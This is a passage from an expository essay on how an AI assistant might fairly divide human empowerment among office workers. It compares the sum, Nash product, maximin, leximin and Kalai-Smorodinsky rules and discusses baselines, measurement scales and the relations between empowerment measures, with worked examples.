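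Maximin escapes this problem because it rules out fewer trade-offs. It does not let small gains to better-off people justify a large loss to whoever ends up worst off. This rules out Clara's loss but not the next person's, because by then Clara is the worst off and is among those who gain. Maximin does not protect people who aren't the worst off in this way, as the reverse case with the hundred colleagues showed.

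According to *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), anyone who accepts even this narrower ban, along with a condition called replication invariance, has to accept maximin. They must then accept imposing a substantial sacrifice on any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to the worst-off person.

Replication invariance means that copying the entire population doesn't change which policy is better. If a policy is right for one office, it should be right for ten identical offices considered together. The sum, the product and maximin all meet this condition, because ten copies multiply the total by ten, raise the product to the tenth power and leave the lowest score unchanged. An assistant could give up the condition, for example by ignoring all gains beyond those of the first hundred people. But then its verdict might depend on whether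 the firm counts as one office or ten, which seems a poor reason for Clara to keep or lose control.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, look for theories that give worse-off people more priority than the sum, which gives them none, but less than leximin, which gives them absolute priority. The Nash product gives them limited priority, but it lets gains accumulate across people, so a thousand colleagues can outweigh Clara.

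### When somebody can't be helped

In the cases so far, the assistant could raise the lowest score. Suppose the firm also has a contractor, Emil, who has 1 bit of empowerment whatever the assistant does. The lowest score is now 1 under every policy that leaves the others with at least 1 bit, so maximin ranks all of these policies equally. It would rank a policy that cut Clara from 10 bits to 1 no lower than one that left her at 10, even if nobody gained from the cut.

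Leximin fixes this. Emil's score is the same under both policies, so leximin compares the second-lowest scores, which are 10 bits if Clara keeps her control and 1 bit if she loses it, and Clara therefore keeps it. Leximin also requires the assistant to improve anyone's score when it can do so without lowering another's, whereas maximin may rank the two options equally. Rawls's own version of leximin, as Shenoy and Martin set it out, compares representative members of economic classes. An assistant that copied this and scored each department by a typical member could overlook Clara, so it has to compare individuals to protect her.

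Leximin doesn't help with Harsanyi's objection, because the reverse case has no tie to break and leximin cuts the hundred colleagues to 1.01 bits just as maximin does. Its choice can also change abruptly. As long as Emil's score is fixed, leximin gives the others as much as possible, but it would switch to a policy that raised his score by 0.0001 bits even if that policy reduced everyone else to 1.01. An assistant that estimates scores from simulations will make errors much larger than that, so whole departments could lose their control because of sampling noise. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth of a bit would prevent most such accidents, but not those where a score is close to a rounding boundary.

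The Nash product has a similar weakness when somebody's score can't rise above the baseline. Suppose Emil is on leave and has 0 bits under every policy. With a baseline of zero, his gain is zero, and so is the product. A policy that gives everyone else 10 bits scores no better than one that gives them 0.1. Mandal and Gan point out that every policy is then optimal under both the product and maximin, so neither rule can be used to choose between policies.

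Caragiannis and colleagues describe the usual repair, which has two stages:

1. Find a largest group of people who can all have positive gains at the same time.
2. Choose the policy with the largest product of gains within that group.

With Emil out of the calculation, the product can protect Clara and her colleagues again. Leaving him out does him no harm, since the assistant couldn't have helped him anyway. But leaving someone out does harm them when the assistant could help either of two people but not both. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) gives an example in which two of three people want only the same single item. One of them has to go without, so every division has a product of zero. The repaired rule serves two people and leaves one with nothing they value.

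When not everyone can get positive value, who gets left out depends on how the rule is written. Caragiannis and colleagues allow any choice among equally large groups of people who can, because their fairness results hold either way. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* first maximises the number of people with positive value, then the product of their values, so the product also decides between groups of the same size. Suppose Ana and Ben both depend on the last free switch, which would give Ana 1 bit but Ben only half a bit because his device is faulty. The second version gives it to Ana. In an ordinary division, Ben's lower efficiency would not affect his share under the product, but here it leaves him with nothing. A coin toss would be fairer to him, and so would taking turns if the assistant can arrange it.

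Leaving people with nothing is reasonably defensible when dividing goods. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it only happens to someone who values fewer items than there are people. If that person sorted the goods into one pile per person, at least one pile would be worthless to them, so their maximin share is also zero. The researchers consider such cases highly unlikely in practice. An assistant that measures control over the next hour may meet them more often, because many people are asleep, travelling or otherwise unable to affect anything during that hour. If the baseline is the score each person would have without the assistant, the problem arises with anyone the assistant can't help.

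The repair also leaves the product as extreme as maximin when someone starts at zero. Suppose the assistant could raise Emil from 0 bits to 0.01 by cutting everyone else from 10 bits to 0.01. The product would rise from zero to a tiny positive number, so the rule would allow the change. The two-stage version would too, because one more person would have a positive gain. If Emil already had 0.01 bits, the same rule would let the assistant take only a little from the others to double it.

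### Which conditions each rule meets

Economists describe these differences with three conditions on how a rule ranks sets of scores. Strict monotonicity, which Fan and colleagues call the most basic requirement, says that raising one person's score without lowering anyone else's makes the result better. The Pigou–Dalton principle says that the result is also better when a better-off person gives a worse-off person an amount smaller than the gap between them. Hammond equity goes further, because it applies however much the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses. As long as the better-off person still has at least as much as the other, the result counts as at least as good, or as better in the strict version.

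Suppose Clara has 2 bits and a colleague has 10. Moving 1 bit from the colleague to Clara leaves the sum at 12, so it isn't an improvement under the sum rule, but the product rises from 20 to 27. Suppose instead that Clara goes from 2 bits to 2.1 and her colleague falls from 10 to 2.2. Hammond equity also favors this change, but the sum falls from 12 to 4.3 and the product from 20 to about 4.6.

| Rule | Strict monotonicity | Pigou–Dalton | Hammond equity |
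|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | No, it is indifferent | No |
| Nash product, zero baselines | Yes, unless someone else is at zero | Yes, unless someone else is at zero | No |
| Maximin | No | Never objects, but may be indifferent | Yes, but not the strict version |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the strict version |

Hammond equity compares only two people at a time, but it can be applied repeatedly. Suppose Clara has 1 bit and her hundred colleagues have 10 each. In each of a hundred steps, Clara gains 0.0001 bits and a different colleague falls from 10 bits to 1.01. Every step meets the condition, and at the end all 101 people have 1.01 bits. Anyone who accepts Hammond equity and wants a consistent ranking must therefore accept the sacrifice that Harsanyi objected to.

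Heitzig and Potham set a milder requirement, combining the Pigou–Dalton principle with a condition called limited trade-off. Under this condition, when two people are equally powerful, some losses to one are too large for any gain to the other to make up for. The sum rule fails the condition because a one-bit gain to one person always makes up for a one-bit loss to the other. Maximin meets it because no gain to one makes up for any loss to the other. The Nash product meets it only for a total loss, which no gain can make up for. If two people have 10 bits each and one falls to 1 bit, the product returns to its original value once the other reaches 100 bits.

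In practice few people could gain 90 bits, so the product strongly protects someone from being sacrificed for one other person. It protects them much less from being sacrificed for a crowd, because 232 people who gain a tenth of a bit each can justify the same loss, even though together they gain only about 23 bits. The limited trade-off condition compares two people at a time, so it doesn't by itself determine how many of Clara's colleagues would be enough.

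## What starting point should the Nash product measure gains from?

The examples so far have mostly set everyone's baseline at zero, which makes the Nash product look simpler than it is. In bargaining, the natural baseline is what each person gets if talks fail. An assistant works out its answer without any talks, so its designers have to choose a baseline some other way.

### Nash's bargaining problem

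Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives each of them some utility, so it is a point on a graph, and Nash set the utility of not cooperating at zero for both. He took the set of points to be convex, because two people can always toss a coin between two agreements. He then asked what two rational people who are equally good at bargaining should expect to get, and imposed four conditions, or axioms, on the answer:

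- Efficiency: no other available agreement is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: the agreement doesn't depend on the units of either person's utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the answer.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. If we choose units in which each person gains exactly 1 from that agreement, no available agreement can give the two of them a total above 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it with a large chance of the original agreement would raise the product above 1, which is the maximum. All the available agreements therefore lie on or below the line where the gains total 2, so a large symmetric square with one side on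 that line can enclose them. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select the point where both gain 1. That point is also in the original, smaller set, so the independence axiom selects it there too. Scale invariance means the rule must choose the same agreement in the original units.

In Nash's own example, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11. Bill hasn't necessarily gained more than Jack, because each man's utility is measured in arbitrary units.

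### When nobody bargains

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a bargaining rule can be read as describing what negotiators will agree on, as Nash intended, or as prescribing a good compromise, as an arbitrator would. An assistant is in the arbitrator's position, except that its decision takes effect whether or not anyone accepts it. Some of the axioms therefore need a new justification. For example, Nash based symmetry on equal bargaining skill, but an assistant has to base it on a duty to treat people alike.

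One could still argue that the assistant merely saves people the trouble of negotiating. Kıbrıs reports some support for this from Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, who showed that when two people take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash product's solution as they become more patient. But real negotiations also reward people for things that have little to do with fairness. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff that the candidate wants to be high. The Nash product sets the tariff at half the maximum if both are neutral about risk, but at a third if the candidate is more averse to risk. The same arithmetic would give a smaller share of a resource to someone whose empowerment, in bits, levels off quickly as they get more of it. An assistant would need a better reason for doing that than that negotiation would produce the same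 result.

The baseline is affected most. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one negotiator can cause disagreement by refusing. Ben usually can't do this with an assistant that his whole office uses. It will keep running if he objects, so he can't bring about the situation he would be in without it.

### Ten bits to share

Suppose Ana and Ben can divide 10 bits between them in any way, and each bit one of them gains costs the other exactly one. With baselines of 0 and 0, the Nash product gives them 5 each. If Ana's baseline is 4 and Ben's is still 0, only 6 bits count as gains. The product splits those equally, so Ana gets 7 bits and Ben gets 3. In general,

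Ana's score = 5 + (Ana's baseline − Ben's baseline) / 2

provided the baselines don't add up to more than 10. The Nash product takes whatever advantage the baseline contains and adds an equal share of the rest.

Raising a person's baseline has much the same effect as giving that person more weight. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of the Nash product, which drops the symmetry axiom and raises each person's gain to a power that represents their bargaining strength. With zero baselines, weights of 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben also give Ana 7 bits and Ben 3. Designers who would never openly give Ana more than twice Ben's weight could accidentally produce the same result through their choice of baseline.

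The formula also gives people a motive to raise their own baselines before the assistant acts. Each bit Ana adds to hers gets her half a bit more in the final division. With N people sharing a fixed total, it gets her 1 − 1/N bits more, because the gain left to divide shrinks by one bit and everyone shares that loss equally. In a firm of 101, she would keep 99% of what she added. The same motive exists when the edge is curved. According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), raising one person's baseline alone increases that person's payoff under the best-known bargaining solutions.

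Ana gains just as much by lowering Ben's baseline. If both start at 4, they end with 5 bits each, but if she can first reduce his 4 to 0, she ends with 7. Nash's 1950 theory excluded such moves by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. The later theory is the one that applies to an office where one colleague can lock another out of a room.

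### Four possible baselines

Zero empowerment is the simplest baseline. It favours people who would have little control without the assistant, because it ignores the advantages others already have. The assistant doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can raise their baseline by grabbing things early. Fan and colleagues in effect use a zero baseline when they train agents to maximise the geometric mean of users' rewards. But people can end up with less than they would have had without the assistant. If Ana could manage 8 of the 10 bits on her own, a zero baseline still leaves her with 5.

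The world without the assistant is the starting point closest to Nash's idea of no cooperation, but it favours people who already do well by themselves, and it is hard to calculate. Yang and colleagues compare assistants while holding people's behaviour fixed, which is a reasonable way to isolate an assistant's effect in a simulation. But if a firm had no scheduling assistant, its staff would book rooms themselves. A model with fixed behaviour might have them sending requests to an assistant that isn't there, which would understate how well they would manage. The estimate also gets worse with time, since after ten years nobody will know how the office would have worked without the assistant. And because the baseline depends on what people can do alone, they could gain by reserving rooms or fitting private locks before the assistant arrives.

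The status quo baseline is the scores people have when the assistant starts work, or at some other chosen date. It favours people who currently hold control, whether or not they would have kept it. It is fairly easy to compute because the assistant measures an existing situation. On the first day it may be the same as the world without the assistant, but the two soon differ. If the assistant updates the baseline every morning, yesterday's division becomes today's minimum, and people can gain by grabbing control on any day. A division of 7 and 3 would then last as long as 10 bits were available. If the total fell to 8 bits, no policy would keep everyone at their baseline, and the rule could not select one. Fixing the date avoids this, though new staff would have no baseline.

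Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as a loss compared with a reference assistant. To represent "no assistance" in their experiments, they use an assistant that picks its actions uniformly at random. They don't propose it as a baseline for bargaining. A random baseline is easy to compute in a simulator, but it favours whoever suffers least from random interference, which depends on what the assistant can do. In one of their conditions, the assistant can freeze a bystander for three time steps. If random freezing cut Ben's baseline from 4 bits to 2 while Ana's stayed at 4, the division of the 10 bits would shift from 5 each to 6 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Ben would lose one bit because the assistant had gained the ability to freeze him, even if it never did so.

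Randomness can also raise a baseline. Someone boxed into a corner stays there without an assistant, but an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes let them out. People could still benefit by putting resources where random actions can't disturb them. A random assistant makes some sense as a reference for testing whether a trained assistant does harm, but it is a poor measure of what people are entitled to.

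### Nobody worse off than without the assistant

A major advantage of the no-assistant baseline is that nobody's score can end up below what it would have been without the assistant, because the rule only considers policies that keep everyone at or above their baseline. The assistant can normally find such a policy by doing nothing, although even an idle robot may leave someone below their baseline if it is blocking a doorway.

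Neither the sum nor maximin gives this guarantee. In the example with 12 switches, each switch is worth 1 bit to Ana and half a bit to Ben. Suppose that without the assistant, Ana would have 6 switches, Ben would have 2, and 4 would be unused.

| Rule | Switches (Ana / Ben) | Ana's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 / 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Sum | 12 / 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Maximin | 4 / 8 | 4 | 4 |
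| Nash product, no-assistant baseline | 8 / 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum, if nobody may lose | 10 / 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Maximin, if nobody may lose | 6 / 6 | 6 | 3 |

The sum takes away Ben's only bit, and maximin takes 2 bits from Ana. Kıbrıs notes that the sum ignores the disagreement point, and that limiting the choice to outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as at that point can fix this. The last two rows of the table apply that limit to both rules, so guaranteeing that no one loses doesn't require a product. The product differs in how it divides the gains. It gives Ana and Ben two unused switches each, whereas the limited sum gives all four to Ana and limited maximin gives all four to Ben.

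The guarantee would also help Clara, whose 100 colleagues each stood to gain a tenth of a bit at her expense. If she would have her 10 bits without the assistant, the assistant can't take any of them, however many colleagues would benefit. But the baseline doesn't protect any bits she has only because of the assistant. The guarantee also covers only the number of bits, so a person could keep the same score and still lose the one option they cared about.

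The main objection is that this baseline entrenches inequality. Suppose that without the assistant Ana would have 10 switches and Ben 2, with none unused. The assistant couldn't give Ben any of Ana's switches, because that would put her below her baseline. This would be true whether Ana had paid for her switches, arrived in the building first or pushed Ben out of the way. Even when there is something new to share, she keeps her full head start.

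People make plans that depend on what they already have, which is a decent reason not to take it away. It doesn't show that a person who has more should also get more of whatever the assistant adds. The level below which no one should fall can therefore differ from the starting point for measuring gains. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, let the final allocation depend on both the status quo and the threat point, and got a class of solutions instead of one formula.

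A simpler way to use two reference points is to multiply scores counted from zero but never push anyone below their no-assistant score. If Ana would have 4 of the 10 bits without the assistant and Ben none, they would get 5 each, instead of the 7 and 3 they would get if gains were measured from their no-assistant scores. If she would have 8 without it, they would get 8 and 2 instead of 9 and 1. Ana would gain nothing by raising her no-assistant score from 0 to 4 beforehand, though she would still benefit from raising it above 5. The assistant also couldn't correct an unequal division if Ana and Ben already held all 10 bits between them. For an assistant that joins an existing office, this looks like a better default than the ordinary Nash product with either baseline.

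### Does it matter what people could have had?

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's four axioms. Nash argued that if two people would settle on some bargain when many were possible, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue certain others, as long as their chosen bargain stays available. This defence appeals to agreement, so it is weaker when nobody agrees to anything. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) argues against the axiom.

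The best-known alternative is from Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). It gives everyone the same fraction, as large as possible, of the most they could each gain without anyone falling below their baseline. With the 12 switches and zero baselines, Ana and Ben get 6 switches each, which is half of their maximum. The Nash product chooses the same division, and the two solutions always agree for two people when the edge of the set of possible outcomes is straight.

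The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution choose different divisions when the edge has a corner. Suppose a new safety rule limits Ana to controlling 6 switches through the assistant, but exempts Ben because his slow device makes him less of a hazard. The even split is still allowed, so it still has the highest Nash product. But Ana's maximum has fallen to 6 bits, the same as Ben's, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives them 4 bits each. Ana drops to 4 switches and Ben rises to 8, even though the rule only removed divisions that the assistant wasn't going to choose.

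The Nash product can leave a person with less even when the available options improve. Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach at most 10 bits, and the best compromise gives them 7 each. The firm then buys equipment that makes it possible to give Ana 10 and Ben 6, or any mixture of that division and one that gives Ana 0 and Ben 10. For every score Ana might have, Ben can now have at least as much as before, and often more. But maximizing the Nash product gives Ana 10 and Ben 6, because 60 is more than 49, so Ben drops from 7 bits to 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both of them about 7.1. Kıbrıs explains that Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with a condition that rules out losses like Ben's: when new possibilities leave everyone else's maximum unchanged, a person must not end up with less.

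Which of these is worse depends on how the assistant changes over time. If its capabilities grow, people will reasonably object when an improvement reduces their control, which favours Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. But that solution also gives people a reason to inflate their maximum. Ana could regain two switches by getting the safety rule lifted, even if she never intended to run more than 6. The assistant also has to find the best policy for each person separately before it can compare fractions, which means 101 extra calculations in a firm of 101 people.

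Switching to their solution doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. With 10 bits to share and baselines of 4 and 0, Ana and Ben could each gain at most 6 bits. The solution gives each of them half of that, so they end up with 7 and 3, the same division as under the Nash product.

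## Which rules survive a change in how empowerment is measured?

Computing empowerment with natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2 gives the answer in nats, and every score is about 0.69 times as large as in bits. Ben keeps his switches under all three rules, as he should, because nobody's control has changed. But other changes that seem equally harmless do move switches from one person to another, and which changes do so depends on the rule.

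Economists faced the same problem with utility, which has no natural unit. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) traces their approach to a book Sen published in 1970. They first decide which features of the scores carry information and which are arbitrary, then accept a rule only if changing the arbitrary features never changes its result. If only the order of each person's own scores matters, the result must stay the same when one person's scale is stretched in any way that keeps that order. If one bit of empowerment means the same for everyone, far fewer changes are arbitrary, so more rules are usable.

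### Five changes of scale

The table shows how the three rules respond to five changes. In the rows about factors, each baseline changes along with its owner's scores.

| Change to the scores | Sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same factor for everyone (bits to nats) | Same choice: all totals change in proportion | Same choice: all products change in proportion | Same choice: the order of all the scores stays the same |
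| A separate factor for each person | Can change: some people's bits now count for more | Same choice: all products change in proportion | Can change: somebody else may now be lowest |
| A separate amount added for each person | Same choice: all totals rise by the same amount | Same choice only if each baseline moves by its owner's amount | Can change: somebody else may now be lowest |
| One increasing transformation for everyone (bits to options) | Can change: equal gains become unequal | Can change: equal percentage gains become unequal | Same choice: the order of all the scores stays the same |
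| A separate increasing transformation for each person | Can change: equal gains become unequal | Can change: equal percentage gains become unequal | Can change: somebody else may now be lowest |

Leximin behaves like maximin in every row.

These properties come close to defining the rules. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, start from three conditions. First, the ranking of two policies depends only on people's scores under those two policies (this is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it isn't Nash's axiom of the same name). Second, raising one person's score without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. Third, it makes no difference which person has which score. The sum is the only rule that meets these conditions and also keeps the same ranking when each person's scores are shifted by a separate constant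 and everyone's are multiplied by a common positive factor.

If the choice must instead stay the same whenever the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's scores, only leximin is left, given two more conditions. People whose scores don't depend on the choice must not affect it, and the rule must not be leximin's mirror image, which favours the best-off. Plain maximin is ruled out because it doesn't count every individual improvement. Arrow showed that if the choice must stay the same even when a different increasing transformation is applied to each person's scores, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the assistant follows only one person's scores.

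Weymark and Tsui (1997) prove a similar result for the product in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. When all scores are positive, weighted products are the only continuous rankings that stay the same when each person's score is multiplied by a separate positive factor and that always rank an outcome higher if one person's score rises and nobody's falls. A weighted product raises each score to a positive power and then multiplies the results. If the ranking must also treat everybody alike, the powers are equal, which gives the Nash product with baselines of zero.

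The result depends on the scores being positive. If somebody can have a score of zero, no continuous ranking meets the conditions. The product fails because it stays at zero while one person's score is zero, however much anyone else's improves. If scores can also be negative, only dictatorship meets the conditions, even when they are weakened so that an improvement has to count only if everyone improves at once. Empowerment is never negative, so the product is fairly safe with that measure. Goal-attainment power can be negative unless every state satisfies at least one of the possible goals, which Heitzig and Potham require.

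Shifting everyone's score by the same amount can also change the Nash product's choice, though not the sum's or maximin's. Goal-attainment power discounts later success, so if a delay halves everyone's discounted chance of reaching every goal, and ζ = 2, all scores fall by 2 bits. In the example with 12 switches, taking 2 bits off both people's scores while leaving the baselines at zero moves the product's choice from 6 switches each to 5 for Ana and 7 for Ben. Heitzig and Potham require that such a delay not affect their own formula's ranking.

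### The sum of bits is a product of options

A person with Eᵢ bits has kᵢ = 2^Eᵢ effective options. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

Σᵢ Eᵢ = Σᵢ log2 kᵢ = log2 (Πᵢ kᵢ)

The total number of bits is the logarithm of the product of people's numbers of options. A logarithm rises with the number inside it, so the same policy maximizes both. The sum rule applied to bits is therefore the same as the Nash product rule applied to options with baselines of zero options. A designer who rejects the sum of bits as unfair and multiplies people's numbers of options instead is still using the same rule.

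In the switch example, giving Ana all 12 switches leaves her with 4,096 options and Ben with 1, so the product is 4,096. An even split gives them 64 and 8, and the product is only 512. Maximizing the product therefore leaves Ben with no switches, which the Nash product is supposed to prevent. It fails here because a person with no control still has one option, so the product never falls to zero.

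Setting each baseline at one option restores the protection, because if Ben gets no switches, his gain is zero and so is the product. The best division is now 10 switches for Ana and 2 for Ben, where their gains of 1,023 options and 1 option multiply to 1,023. (With 9 and 3, the product is about 934.) One option equals zero bits, so measuring gains in bits keeps the same baseline, but the product is then largest when each person gets 6 switches. Designers can therefore agree on the Nash product and the baseline and still disagree about 4 of the 12 switches. They also have to decide whether going from 4 options to 8 is the same gain as going from 2 to 4, as it is in bits, or twice the gain, as it is in options.

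The sum depends on the scale too. When Ana and Ben shared 12 doors, the sum of bits split them evenly. If the assistant adds up options instead, the total is 12 for every split that leaves both people at least one door, but 13 if one person gets all the doors, because the other can still stay put, which counts as an option. The even split therefore came from the logarithm. On either scale, maximin gives them 6 doors each, and in the switch example it gives Ana 4 and Ben 8, which leaves each of them with 4 bits, or 16 options.

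Heitzig and Potham give a reason to prefer bits. Suppose a person's situation has two parts that don't affect each other, and every goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other. Heitzig and Potham require that the person's power in the whole be the sum of their power in the parts, so the formula must include a logarithm. Empowerment measured in bits also adds up this way, since two independent switches are worth 2 bits.

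According to Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice*, the standard way to construct a ratio scale is to compare things that can be joined together so that their numbers add. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero and an arbitrary unit. In another paper, Nebel (2024) says that a ratio scale shared by everyone is the strongest plausible scale for measuring welfare. Formally, empowerment in bits seems to be on such a scale.

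The options scale can describe combined switches just as well, though, by multiplying instead of adding, so two switches with two options each give four options together. Adding is a convenient way to describe independent controls, but it doesn't show that an assistant should care as much about taking one person from 1 option to 2 as about taking another from 512 to 1,024.

### Giving each person their own scale

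A designer can easily score Ana and Ben in different units by accident. Suppose they can reset their switches once an hour, and the assistant scores the whole sequence of settings. A designer who thinks Ben's work moves more slowly might measure Ana over one hour and Ben over two. This doubles Ben's score under every division, so each of his switches counts for 1 bit, the same as one of hers.

Before the change, the sum rule gave Ana every switch. Now every division totals 12 bits, so the rule ranks them all equally. Maximin gave Ana 4 switches and Ben 8, and now gives them 6 each. Ben loses two switches because his empowerment was measured over a longer period. The product gives them 6 each both before and after the change. Fan and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since designers who use the product don't have to tune the relative size of different people's rewards.

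Dividing each score by the person's own maximum has the same effect. Ana could have at most 12 bits and Ben at most 6, so the division makes each of his bits count for twice as much as each of hers. This puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also replaces maximin with a different rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with baselines of zero.

Deciding what to include in the measure can shift people's scores by different amounts. Suppose Ben has three more switches at home, which work reliably and which the assistant can't reassign. Counting them adds 3 bits to his score however the other 12 switches are divided. The sum rule still gives all 12 to Ana. Maximin now gives each of them 6, because Ben already has some control. The product rule with baselines of zero gives Ana 9 and Ben 3, but if Ben's baseline also rises by 3 bits, the rule again gives them 6 each.

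All three rules fail if the units are badly mixed up. If a programming error left Ana's score in bits but converted Ben's to a number of options, the sum rule would give Ben every switch, the product rule would give Ana 3 and Ben 9, and maximin would give them 6 each.

### Changes that no rule survives

All the changes so far keep each person's own situations in the same order. More switches give Ben a higher score whether it is measured in bits, nats or options. Other measurement decisions can reverse the order for a single person, and then choosing a different rule doesn't help. With only one beneficiary, the total, the lowest score and the product all equal that person's score, so all three rules choose the policy with the highest score. If a new measure reverses the ranking of two policies, all three choices change.

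Changing the time horizon can reverse which of two options gives a person more empowerment. Suppose the assistant can let Clara choose one of 8 rooms in the morning for the whole day, or choose between 2 rooms every hour. Over the first hour, the single choice gives her 3 bits of empowerment and the hourly choice gives her 1. Over five hours, if the assistant scores the whole sequence of rooms, the single choice still gives her 3 bits, but the hourly choices give her 5.

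The level of detail at which the assistant describes the world can also change which of two people counts as more empowered. Jung and colleagues point out that in a continuous world without noise, every action usually has its own slightly different outcome, so empowerment is always at its maximum. They therefore add a little random noise to their simulations and interpret it as limited resolution in the agent's actions or sensors. The choice of how much noise to add affects how much empowerment a dimmer gives. If the assistant can tell 4 brightness levels apart, a dimmer gives a person 2 bits, less than the 3 bits from three on/off switches. If it can tell 16 apart, the dimmer gives 4 bits, which is more than the switches. Heitzig and Potham list the granularity of the world model among the places where a system like theirs could go wrong.

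Replacing empowerment with effective empowerment can have perverse results. The colleague who always takes the same one of her four rooms has 0 bits of effective empowerment. If the assistant takes away that room and one other, and she chooses at random between the remaining two, her score rises to 1 bit. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore take away the room she likes best, under any of the three rules.

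Estimation is another source of disagreement, because channel capacity takes a lot of computation in large environments. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that some well-known work on assistance uses a stand-in. Du and colleagues, who proposed human empowerment as an extra reward for an assistant in 2020, measured the diversity of the final states a person could reach. Such a measure can be high when outcomes are random, even if the person has no control over them. For example, a person whose only button leads at random to one of 8 outcomes can reach more states than a person with two buttons that reliably lead to different outcomes, but the first person has 0 bits of empowerment and the second has 1.

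### How far the measures can come apart

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also work out how these measures are related for one person. They introduce another quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It tells us how many bits an observer who sees everything that happens would learn about what the person was trying to do. They prove that

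B ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

where B is a number computed from goal-attainment power. Here both kinds of empowerment cover the whole sequence of states. Effective empowerment takes all the person's possible goals together, and empowerment allows for behaviour that reacts to events along the way.

Reading from the right, the first step is the familiar one that effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment. A goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions put into them. The last step uses an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal the person attained. If people usually get what they are after, the guess is usually right. For N goals, the error rate e is at most 1 − 2^I/N, where I is goal-attainment power. A result from information theory called Fano's inequality then gives

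B = log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1)

with e set to that limit, and h(e) standing for the entropy of an event with probability e. (If the limit is no better than random guessing, B is zero.) This step assumes that all the goals are equally likely beforehand and that no sequence of events satisfies two of them.

For the person with two buttons that each produce the other button's outcome one time in ten, N = 2 and e = 0.1, so B is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The person's empowerment is also 0.53 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. That is a reason to check the work, and small cases like this one are easy to check by hand.

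High goal-attainment power guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment without being able to reach any of her goals. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one policy, the assistant lets her flip any one of 7 toggles, or none, at each step, but she can't reach any of the goals. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the toggles are frozen, but she can reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one. That makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment gives her the toggles, and adding more toggles or steps widens the gap without limit.

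This matters particularly for maximin, because an assistant that has to raise the lowest score in an office could do it by giving the worst-off person a panel of lights that nobody looks at.

Goal revelation has a different flaw. Suppose a person has two goals, and an interface delivers the one she asks for nine times in ten and visibly fails otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose somebody swaps the two outcomes and she keeps pressing the same buttons. She never gets what she wants, and B falls from 0.53 to zero. But an observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal just as often, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the capacity doesn't depend on which button does what.

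The measures often disagree about which situation is best in random environments too, not only in extreme examples like these. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations in which a person chose once among 8 actions and could end up with any of 5 outcomes. The chain held in all 50,000 situations. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and B in 41.8%.

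They compare this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, since two random picks out of 50 would agree only 2% of the time. On average, the situation with the highest B was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, so choosing by one measure usually gave a good result by the other. But every outcome in these simulations was one of the person's goals, and none of the interfaces had swapped outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations therefore leave out both causes of the largest disagreements.

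Heitzig and Potham have an earlier result, their Proposition 3, that seems to point the other way. It shows that goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment, on four conditions:

- One person makes a single choice.
- The possible goals are exactly the possible outcomes.
- The person always takes the action most likely to achieve the goal.
- The reliability exponent ζ is 1.

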